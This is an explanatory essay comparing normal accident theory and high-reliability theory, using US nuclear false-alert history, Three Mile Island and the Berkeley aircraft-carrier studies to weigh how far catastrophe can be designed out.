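# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory applied to nuclear warning and command

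## What do nuclear warning and command systems do, and how can they fail?

A nuclear warning and command system consists of the sensors, computers, communications links and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. The United States built much of its system between the late 1950s and the 1970s, for a war in which Soviet missiles would land about half an hour after launch. No error in that system has started a nuclear war, but it has produced false warnings of attack since at least 1960, and bomber crews who received orders through it sometimes crashed with nuclear weapons aboard or dropped them by mistake.

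Researchers who study organizations disagree about how to interpret that record. Normal accident theory, proposed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that systems of this kind will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. High-reliability theory holds that some organizations can run hazardous systems with very few serious failures. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, tested both theories against formerly classified records of the US nuclear forces, and much of the later debate starts from that book.

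### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), based on an investigation by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, gives the fullest public description of the Cold War system. It describes detection in two steps. Infrared satellites first pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor. Minutes later, ground radars track the missile. PAVE PAWS watches for submarine missiles off the east and west coasts, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) watches for intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Heat and radar reflection are different physical phenomena, so a natural event that sets off one kind of sensor should not set off the other.

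Warning time depends on the sensor and on where the missile is launched. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (National Security Archive, 2012) puts the warning from BMEWS, which the Pentagon had by the early 1960s, at about 15 minutes. The satellites that followed around 1970 raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes, nearly the whole flight of a missile from Soviet territory. A separate 1960s system for missiles launched from submarines close to the coast gave only 3 to 7 minutes.

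All the sensor data go to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where officers judge whether North America is under attack. In 1980 the satellites and PAVE PAWS also sent data directly to three other posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, that center's alternate, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Staff at those posts could compare the sensors' own data with NORAD's processed version. NORAD assessed attacks but did not respond to them, and Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the two jobs separate. The warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether a missile is real, according to a radio report from Ideastream Public Media (2017).

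When the data were ambiguous, the four posts joined one of three grades of telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to decide whether a detection mattered. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America, then 2,159 and 69 in the first half of 1980. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. The highest grade, the missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

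Threat assessment conferences were uncommon but not extremely rare. Hart and Goldwater list four between January 1979 and June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists five because it includes the one on 6 June 1980, when a faulty component produced its second false attack warning in four days. An earlier note by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, suggests that this rate was not unusual. His *Daily Report Item* (1978) recorded the third such conference of that year by 21 June. It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in a radar system. Real launches could also trigger a conference. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the Soviet Union launched missiles on a training exercise in March 1980, and that the range of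 possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Odom (1979) also described taking such a call in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, he picked up the telephone and heard NORAD repeating that it had "high confidence" in a radar detection of a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The rules required the duty officer in the Pentagon to call Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs as well. The officer did not call them because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom took comfort that he could have put the president on the line at once, but added that the president would have had only "uncertain data on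 which no confident decision could have been made".

The forces started to move well before anyone had such confidence. Bombers on the ground need several minutes to get clear of their bases, so SAC sent crews to their aircraft and had them start engines on early indications of attack. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told President Carter that this had to happen on any missile warning, however unlikely the warning might look in retrospect. Brown argued that nothing irreversible had occurred. That is right for bombers, because a commander can call them back. But *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, by the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that missiles carry no mechanism for recall or self-destruction.

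Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that reserved the decision for the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary and military leaders, hear their assessment, and choose from prepared plans in a satchel that an aide carries. The president would then confirm their identity with codes from a card, and the order would go to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which took over SAC's role in 1992. The president does not need anyone's agreement. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. A submarine missile fired close to shore would give only 3 to 7 minutes of warning, which leaves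 no time for this process. This is one reason planners put so much effort into getting bombers and airborne command posts off the ground.

### Alert levels and launch on warning

The conferences dealt with particular warnings, while a separate scale, the defense readiness condition (DEFCON), sets the general readiness of the forces. It runs from 5, for normal peacetime readiness, to 1, for a nuclear war that is imminent or under way. Different commands can be at different levels at the same time. In October 1962, SAC went to DEFCON 2 while most other US forces were at DEFCON 3. A change of level usually follows political events, whereas SAC could send crews to their bombers on a single warning without changing its DEFCON. But officers may see a false alert very differently when forces are already at high readiness and an attack seems plausible than they would in a quiet week.

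Launch on warning means firing missiles on evidence that an attack is on its way, before it lands. It appeals to planners because missiles in silos sit at known locations, and a president who waits may lose them. US officials usually use the term "launch under attack", and the Defense Department presents it as an option, not a plan. In its *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the department kept intercontinental missiles on day-to-day alert and kept the ability to launch them during an attack, but denied that a credible response depends on doing so. It also told planners to keep reducing "any potential pressure" to launch under attack, which concedes that such pressure might exist.

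Critics argue that the option is dangerous, however rarely a president would choose it, because it makes it possible to launch in response to a false warning. If nobody could launch within half an hour, the warning would be found to be false before anyone could act on it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, thought that safeguards, including the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress, weakened once the option entered war plans in the late 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that a president can always wait, and that neither a president nor the advisers would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That reply is fairly persuasive for a calm day, but it depends on how leaders would read the data in a crisis, and there is little direct evidence about that.

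### Always and never

Two demands shape all these arrangements. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and they must never go off or be fired otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Sagan judged that this amounted to asking the military commands "to do the impossible", in a passage that the blogger Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

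Early-warning satellites look for the heat of a missile launch, but other sources on the Earth's surface and in the atmosphere give off similar heat. Engineers have to choose how closely a signal must resemble a missile's before the system raises an alarm. A low threshold will miss almost no launches but will cause many false alarms. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real launch. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but this tradeoff is unavoidable for any given sensor.

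Real attacks are so rare that if the alarm threshold is low enough to guard against surprise, nearly every alarm will be false. The 147 display conferences about possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980 averaged about one every 3.7 days. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day was 1 in 100,000, and that a real attack was certain to trigger such a conference. The chance that any one conference concerned a real attack would then be about 1 in 27,000, and an officer would be sensible to assume a false alarm. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, the chance that the same signal meant a real attack would rise to about 1 in 28. The officer would have far better reason to believe the signal, even though the sensor had not changed. Evidence from a second, independent sensor would change these odds a great deal, which is why the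 officer in October 1979 waited for another radar.

The same conflict affects command of the weapons. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers examine pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cuts them off from Washington. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in 1957, and up to seven senior commanders held some form of this authority from his administration to Gerald Ford's. Pre-delegation protects "always", because killing the president would no longer prevent the country from using its weapons. But it works only if commanders have everything they need to issue a valid order, which also enables them to make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below them. Arceneaux argues that states that delegate this authority early in a crisis endanger stability between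 the two sides.

Sometimes a measure for "never" removes one danger and increases another. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC kept armed bombers in the air around the clock so that no surprise attack could catch them all on the ground, and some of them crashed. The United States ended the practice the day after a crash near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. That removed a major source of weapon accidents but left the bombers' survival dependent on timely warning, which is why, as Brown explained to Carter, SAC had to react even to warnings that were probably false.

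### Four kinds of failure

The terms "nuclear accident" and "close call" cover at least four different kinds of failure.

An accidental detonation is an unintended nuclear explosion caused by a crash, a fire or a fault in the weapon. None has happened, but the Union of Concerned Scientists describes a possible near miss in January 1961, when a bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices failed on one of its two bombs. In other accidents, the conventional explosives in a warhead went off and scattered radioactive material without causing a nuclear explosion.

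An unauthorized launch is the firing of a working weapon without a valid order. No such launch is on record, though the barriers to one have weakened at times. In October 2010 a launch center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for nearly an hour, and Blair worried that the launch crews could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorized attempt during that time.

False alerts, or warnings of an attack that is not happening, are common. In October 1960 the BMEWS radar at Thule picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers classified them as a mass of Soviet missiles. NORAD doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

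An inadvertent nuclear war is one that begins because leaders wrongly believe they are under attack or about to be. A false alert could start one only if leaders believed it and then chose to fire.

Each kind of failure has its own causes and safeguards, so evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. The Goldsboro crash is alarming evidence about the switches in a 1961 bomb but almost none about how a president would treat a false warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists nonetheless lists crashes, lost communications and false warnings together to support taking missiles off high alert, a step that would have made no difference at Goldsboro. The Pentagon's official tally of "Broken Arrows" counts weapons launched, detonated, stolen or lost. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), the journalist Eric Schlosser disputes its total of no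 more than 32, saying that the list has errors and omits key events, but even a perfect list would not measure how often false warnings brought anyone near to war.

The four can still contribute to one another. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* sets out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war might start, and its model includes nuclear explosions outside war as well as false alarms. An accidental explosion at a military base during a crisis could easily be mistaken for the first strike of an attack.

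None of this has ended in nuclear war. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) observe in *Too Close for Comfort* that people in nuclear-armed states commonly take the decades without nuclear use as proof that deterrence works, despite a series of disturbing close calls. Investigators have disagreed even about single events. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people caught the machines' errors. Seven months later, GAO auditors wrote that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Sagan, in a passage that Milan reproduces, judged that over the Cold War as a whole the military commands had done worse than people knew and better than anyone should have expected. Normal accident theorists suspect that much of that unexpected success was luck, while high-reliability theorists look for the practices that produced it.

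## Why does normal accident theory say that catastrophe cannot be designed out?

Normal accident theory began with a paper Charles Perrow wrote in 1979 about the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, for the presidential commission investigating it. Until then Perrow had explained organizations mainly by who held power in them. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalled deciding quickly that "something other than power was at work here", namely the way the plant's parts were connected. His *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) extended the idea to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and missile warning.

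The argument starts from the premise, which hardly anyone disputes, that any part of a system can fail. Perrow counts equipment, design, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings as parts. Engineers therefore add backups and alarms, which handle single failures well. But several small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw, bypassing the backups and misleading the operators. If the process also moves too fast to interrupt, the failures spread. Perrow calls the result a system accident, or normal accident. In a component failure accident, by contrast, the failures follow a sequence that the designers anticipated.

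### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two loops of cooling water. The primary loop carried heat away from the core, and the secondary loop turned that heat into steam for the turbine. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of Perrow's book, gives the sequence of events on 28 March 1979:

1. About a cup of water leaked from a seal in the secondary loop, probably causing a false signal that stopped the loop's pumps.
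2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against two valves that workers had closed for maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights, and operators took eight minutes to discover the problem.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat, as it does for days after a shutdown. Rising pressure opened a relief valve in the primary loop, which then stuck open.
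4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve was closed. It showed only that the system had sent the command to close, not what the valve had done.

All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the core's capacity.

Other pumps were by now forcing cold water into the core. The operators had no gauge for the water level there, so they watched the pressurizer, a surge tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks. It was filling with water, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely, because shock waves could then break the pipes. They cut back the emergency water, which deprived the core of cooling, and more than half of it melted. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into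 the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island put most of the blame on the operators. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow sides with the consultants, arguing that the operators had to decide about the emergency water before anyone could know which choice was wrong. The operators also dismissed a sharp spike in pressure as a probable instrument fault, which was reasonable because other instruments were failing.

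One objection is that the industry had been warned. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only about nine percent of capacity, and its core escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo urging the company to alert other plants, but colleagues were still passing it around when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Perrow replies that organizations receive far more warnings than they can act on, and learn only afterwards which ones mattered. When the company did issue new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months. His reply is only partly convincing, because even though no set of warnings can cover every accident, this one had nearly happened before.

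### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's 1981 article treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same property. The book separates them, which matters because a system can have one without the other.

Interactive complexity depends on how parts affect one another. An interaction is linear if it belongs to the normal sequence of operation, or if it is unplanned but operators can plainly see it coming. A crane dropping its load on a boiler is a linear interaction. An interaction is complex if it is unplanned or unfamiliar and operators cannot see it or quickly understand it. At one nuclear plant, service workers opened a faucet to get water for cleaning and released radioactive gas into the containment building, because valves elsewhere were not yet in their proper positions. Another example is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a submerged wreck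 near New Orleans and tore a tank. The tank had no working connection to the engine, but the two were close together. Oil seeped from the tank into the adjacent pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it vaporized and exploded.

Complexity in this sense is a matter of degree and is not the same as size or technical sophistication. Perrow considers an aircraft factory linear and a university complex. Even in complex systems, most interactions are linear. According to the Ohio University summary, the share is perhaps 90 percent in complex systems and 99 percent in linear ones.

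In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to build in any means of recovery, because operators will have little chance to improvise. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas other manufacturers' designs allowed 15 or 30. A dam is also tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate the failure once part of it gives way. A university is loosely coupled, because if a teacher is absent, someone else can take the class or the students can wait.

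Perrow combined the two properties in a chart:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, mining, military adventures, welfare agencies |

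Normal accidents occur mainly in systems in the top right corner. Perrow placed systems there by judgment, not measurement, so any of the placements can be disputed. Later researchers measured complexity and coupling in oil refineries, and Perrow reports that their results supported the theory. The largest and most complex refineries in their sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years, and changes had built up in them over a period longer than anyone working there could remember.

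Systems can also move out of that corner, as air traffic control did when controllers loosened its coupling with separation rules and narrow routes. Nuclear forces have less room to do this. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the systems for detecting an attack and responding to it must interact for deterrence to work at all.

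### Why analysis cannot catch every combination

In a system with 100 parts, an engineer can examine all 100 single failures, but the parts also form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2) and 161,700 triples (100 × 99 × 98 / 6) that could fail together. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and 1,000 valves form about 166 million triples. These counts exclude the order and timing of failures, which can also change the outcome. Adding a safeguard creates more combinations because the safeguard can fail too.

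Reactor operators trained for accidents that the designers had anticipated, usually with one main cause, because the possible accidents with several causes were almost limitless. Yet most of the serious reactor accidents up to that time had involved several failures.

The arithmetic shows that nobody can check every combination, but not that any particular system contains a catastrophic one. Most combinations are harmless, and engineers can rule out whole classes of them by keeping parts physically separate. To conclude that catastrophe is inevitable, Perrow must also claim that some dangerous combinations will remain and that, given enough years of operation, one of them will occur. That is plausible for a large plant, but the evidence for it is experience with such systems, not the number of combinations.

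### The organizational dilemma

Perrow argues that better management cannot solve the problem, because tight coupling and interactive complexity require opposite kinds of organization. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Interactive complexity requires local discretion, because only the operators closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures, and they may have to depart from the manual. A dam can rely on central control and a university on local discretion, but a nuclear plant needs both, and Perrow "could not find a way to have both".

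Nuclear command faces this dilemma. The president decides whether to fire, but duty officers far below judge which warnings deserve attention. The Pentagon officer who skipped the required calls about a false warning in October 1979 was right, but an officer with that freedom could also hold back a real warning.

Perrow found that designers and managers usually resolved the dilemma by choosing central control and neglected what operators could contribute. He also worried that societies might try to make dangerous technologies safe by having rigid, authoritarian organizations run them.

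### What "normal" means

The word "normal" describes a property of the system and is "not a statement of frequency". Perrow compares system accidents to death, which is normal for people although each person dies only once. These accidents are rare even in the systems most prone to them. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports each year. Perrow estimated that about a tenth of them described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. None of these had become a catastrophe.

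The theory does not treat every disaster as a normal accident. Perrow excluded the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Fukushima because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. Even a serious accident becomes a catastrophe only if other conditions are present. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential to kill, but the wind, the location or some other circumstance prevented mass deaths.

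These limits make the theory more careful but harder to test. It sets no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe record does not count heavily against it, and some critics say that nothing could refute it. In 1981 Perrow predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants within five years, but he extrapolated that number from the past record rather than deriving it from the theory.

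Perrow's definition also fits poorly with his founding example, Three Mile Island. In 2012 he defined a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but in a 2001 article he had written that people at every level of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard. He answered that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. That may be true, but the Three Mile Island accident cannot demonstrate it.

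### False missile warnings

Perrow's account of military early warning is fairly reassuring, even though he put it in the same category as nuclear plants. He wrote that weather, flocks of birds and space launches set off so many alarms that the system "probably has its responses worked out quite well".

Perrow's main example was 9 November 1979, when screens in Colorado, the Pentagon and Hawaii showed a massive Soviet attack because a training tape had got into the live system. Ten fighters took off, and 1,000 land-based missiles went on low-level alert. The blogger iang's *Normal Accident Theory* (2004) reproduces a summary of Perrow's pages by the programmer Dan Bricklin. According to the summary, staff suspected a false alarm within two minutes and were certain after six, while preparing a response to a submarine attack would have taken ten minutes.

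Perrow's account of June 1980 sounds much more like Three Mile Island. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages to the command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two, and then to other numbers. NORAD had no monitor showing what its equipment was sending, which Perrow compared with the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. But staff recognized the alarm of 6 June as false in less than three minutes, because neither satellites nor radars had detected any missiles.

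Perrow's chart classifies the design of the warning system, whereas these passages judge how well people coped with its errors. They coped because they had independent sensors and enough time to consult them, but the system had little slack. In November 1979 the margin was four minutes, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast might have landed before staff were certain. Perrow also relied on public sources, chiefly Hart and Goldwater's report and newspaper stories, and neither alarm came during a confrontation like that of October 1962. His reassurance is reasonable for the alarms he describes, but they are weak evidence of how people would cope in a crisis.

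### Power, interests and the case for abandonment

Perrow later gave more weight to the subject he had set aside in 1979. In the 1999 edition he credited Sagan with showing how groups inside an organization put their own interests ahead of safety, and said he should have placed more emphasis on the confusion and unclear goals found in risky systems. By 2001 he was attributing preventable accidents to pressure to produce, investigations that protected owners and blamed operators, and arrangements that left the public to bear the cost. He objected to accounts of the Challenger launch that blamed NASA's culture, writing, "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power". Managers had overruled engineers who opposed the launch.

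Perrow therefore has two explanations, which need different evidence. The structural explanation is that even careful organizations will have accidents, and the explanation based on power is that many organizations are not careful. The second accounts for more of the famous disasters, but evidence of negligence does little to support the structural claim, which makes normal accident theory distinctive.

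Perrow based his policy advice on a technology's potential for catastrophe and how hard it would be to do without it. He thought societies should tolerate and improve chemical plants, mining and air traffic control. They should restrict DNA research and some marine transport, which carry more risk but would be hard to give up, and abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. For the systems that remain, he recommended separate modules, so that a failure in one would not spread to the rest.

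To put nuclear weapons in that group, Perrow had to add to his theory of accidents a judgment that giving them up would do little harm. Anyone who thinks that nuclear deterrence prevents major wars would expect it to do great harm. Perrow called unilateral nuclear disarmament "a risky venture", though he thought it could reduce the risk of nuclear accidents.

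## How does high-reliability theory explain organizations that rarely fail?

High-reliability theory began in the mid-1980s, when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that a few organizations ran fast, complex and dangerous operations every day and hardly ever had a serious accident. This did not fit Perrow's theory, and everything the group had read suggested that such organizations were bound to fail sooner or later. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin and the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts set out to learn how these organizations avoided accidents. La Porte, like Perrow, had worked for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island.

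The best-known statement of the theory is a 1991 article by La Porte and Paula Consolini, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. Most theories of organization assumed that people learn by trial and error, but air traffic controllers cannot learn to keep aircraft apart that way, because their first error may cause a deadly collision. La Porte and Consolini asked how an organization becomes very good at a task without the failures it would normally learn from.

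### The Berkeley studies

The group chose organizations that already performed well. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the original cases as the US air traffic control system, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's electricity operations in California, and the aircraft carriers Enterprise and Carl Vinson. The group later added Pacific Gas and Electric's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon.

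Three senior researchers followed the carriers for three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned from the tower how to launch and land aircraft. They split up so that no one person's impressions would dominate. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were little use at first, because a researcher has to understand the work before knowing what to ask.

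The carriers were the most puzzling case. Controllers and utilities depend on experienced, stable staff, but a carrier replaces almost its entire crew every forty months and half its officers every year. Nobody on board knows every task, and much of what the crew knows is not written down.

In 1993 Rochlin drew up six criteria for a high-reliability organization, which Roberts reproduces. Such an organization must be both very safe and very productive to keep operating, and cannot easily trade one for the other. It avoids learning its main task by trial and error. It has to manage events as they unfold, because nobody can specify them all in advance. Outsiders will notice and criticize any decline almost at once. Most of these criteria describe the demands on an organization rather than its accident rate, and an organization could face all of these demands and still fail. For this reason,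 Rochlin thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better name.

### Landing an aircraft

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier's crew prepares for a landing. The aircraft's tailhook has to catch a cable stretched across the deck, and an arresting engine below deck brings the aircraft to a stop. Sailors must set the engine for each aircraft's speed and weight. Setting it for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, while setting it for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea. On a busy day, sailors make between 600 and 1,000 of these settings.

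Four engines sit in separate compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand, so one team's slip affects only one engine. All four could be wrong together only if the tower's order was wrong, and the tower has its own independent checks. The tower and the landing signal officer on deck both repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners know how the routine should sound and react almost instantly when something departs from it, even though they don't follow every word.

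A carrier has no room for a spare person for every job, so much of this redundancy comes from people who have other work. Officers and senior sailors learn several jobs and can take over in an emergency. Some units also run below capacity in normal times so they can take on the work of a unit that fails.

In April 1987 the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million settings of the arresting-gear engines, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced chiefs and deck officers guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used that guess to estimate a rate of about one serious error per million settings.

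The Enterprise's clean record does not show that it was safer than the fleet, and the fleet's rate is based on memory. If every setting carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing an aircraft, a ship would still have about a 37 percent chance of completing a million settings without a loss. Crews also did not document the wrong settings that they caught and corrected. Without a count of those errors, nobody can calculate how many accidents the overlapping checks prevented, although they are a large part of the theory's explanation for reliability.

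### Who decides, and who may object

La Porte and Consolini found that authority changed with the pace of work. In routine periods, people followed rank and written procedure. When the pace rose, whoever knew most about the task made the decisions, even if that person was junior. Crews had rehearsed a third arrangement for certain emergencies, with roles assigned in advance.

Events on a flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Officers may later question the sailor's judgment, but they do not punish a mistaken halt, and they often praise a correct one in public. Rank still matters. Rochlin and colleagues observed that officers from different units planned the next day's flights by constant argument and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree. They thought the stable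 hierarchy made this informal bargaining easier because everyone knew their place in it.

Passing authority to the expert is the theory's main answer to Perrow's organizational dilemma, that dangerous systems need central control and local discretion at once. The carrier had both, and switched between them as conditions changed. The answer is persuasive for a flight deck, where a sailor can often see the danger, but less so for Three Mile Island, where the operators closest to the equipment misread what was happening. Passing authority this way works only if somebody has the relevant expertise and the others can recognize who that is.

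The Berkeley group also credited constant training. Almost everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and new arrivals kept questioning old habits. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that the high turnover partly helped, because it prevented the complacency that comes with a stable routine. To save money, the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. The crew got through it, but the researchers could see that the risks were higher. This evidence is useful because they observed the effects of shortened training before any accident drew attention to them, but it comes from only one ship, and they judged the added risk by eye.

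Leaders have to protect all this from pressure to produce. During preparation for a deployment, carrier officers treated safety as fixed and tried to become more efficient within that limit. But in a chapter for a NASA history volume (2006), La Porte argued that these organizations must strive equally for production and safety, rather than always put safety first. A space shuttle that never launches is also a failure. Carriers pack in as many aircraft as they can, which makes moving the aircraft more dangerous, and in wartime commanders accept risks they would refuse in peacetime. In the same chapter, La Porte called for rewarding people who discover and report errors, without assigning blame, and for outside "watchers" such as congressional committees.

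The psychologist Karl Weick, who joined the project early, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the findings to five principles. Members of a reliable organization worry about small failures, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to current operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and pass decisions to people with expertise. Weick and Sutcliffe recommended these habits to organizations of every kind. This made the ideas popular with hospitals and businesses, but it also extended them beyond the small group of organizations the Berkeley researchers had studied.

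### What the founders did not claim

The Berkeley group did not set out to tell managers how to be safe. Rochlin wrote that "making things work better" was neither why the researchers were there nor the purpose of their work. Sagan later condensed their findings into four conditions for safety, but La Porte considered this a misreading. Roberts regrets that "HRO" (high-reliability organization) has become a marketing label, and quotes Weick's worry that an organization that earns the title will think it can move on to other things.

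The researchers also studied only successful organizations, so they could not tell which practices set those organizations apart from less successful ones. A carrier that lost many aircraft might also have trained constantly and used a dozen listeners. Roberts acknowledges this problem and adds that the team knew little about the organizations' histories and may have missed practices that no longer served a purpose.

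The group also studied parts of organizations. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's jobs, and success there need not extend to the rest of the ship. While the Enterprise was building its record of landings, it ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suspected that the grounding was partly due to an unusually difficult exercise that combined two normally separate ones. Roberts thought the bridge, which followed more formal rules, would have benefited from the freedom to object that crews had on the flight deck.

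Reliability of this kind is expensive and can disappear quickly. Rochlin and colleagues warned that the Navy's "can-do" culture made officers reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready, which is dangerous when budgets shrink. According to a 2003 article in the anesthesia safety newsletter APSF, the submarine Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours, as crew members failed to question their commander's actions.

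A recent carrier deployment shows the same vulnerability. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) covers four incidents during the deployment, which lasted from September 2024 to May 2025. A cruiser shot down a friendly jet, the Truman hit a merchant ship, another jet rolled out of the hangar during evasive maneuvers, and in May 2025 the carrier lost a third jet when an arresting cable failed during landing. Investigators blamed a faulty damper for the cable failure and listed poor maintenance, too few sailors, limited knowledge and insufficient training as contributing factors, with combat adding to the strain. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the crew had failed to install the proper washer, an error that a dozen people listening for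 a wrong setting would not have caught.

High-reliability theorists can fairly point out that training and staffing, two of the conditions they had identified, had declined. But if they take every accident as proof that the organization was no longer highly reliable, no accident could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure the conditions first and then see which organizations have accidents.

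### Uncertainty and the power to stop

Perrow's argument depends on combinations of failures that nobody foresaw. Paul Schulman, a political scientist who worked with the Berkeley group, has tried to explain how reliable organizations cope with what they do not know. Schulman (2021) argues that they begin with the events that must never happen, such as a release of radiation, and work backward to the conditions that make a serious error more likely. These "precursors" include high temperatures, lost backups, overloaded operators and distrust between departments. Managers try to stay well away from these conditions, even when the calculated chance of disaster is very small.

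Uncertainty can itself be a precursor to failure. Staff ask whether their instruments are accurate, whether their model of the system is right, and what they have left out. If they cannot answer, they may stop. An air traffic controller who announces "I find myself in unstudied conditions" can close a sector of airspace, and reactor operators have shut down plants because the plants were in a state that nobody had analyzed. Operators need only recognize that conditions are unfamiliar, even if they cannot foresee the particular combination of failures that Perrow worries about.

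Schulman also thinks that unforeseeable events seldom cause major accidents. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, he argues, people knew or should have known about the danger, but those who could act either did not receive the knowledge or disregarded it. The ignored warning from Davis-Besse supports him, although Perrow's reply that such warnings stand out only in hindsight applies here too.

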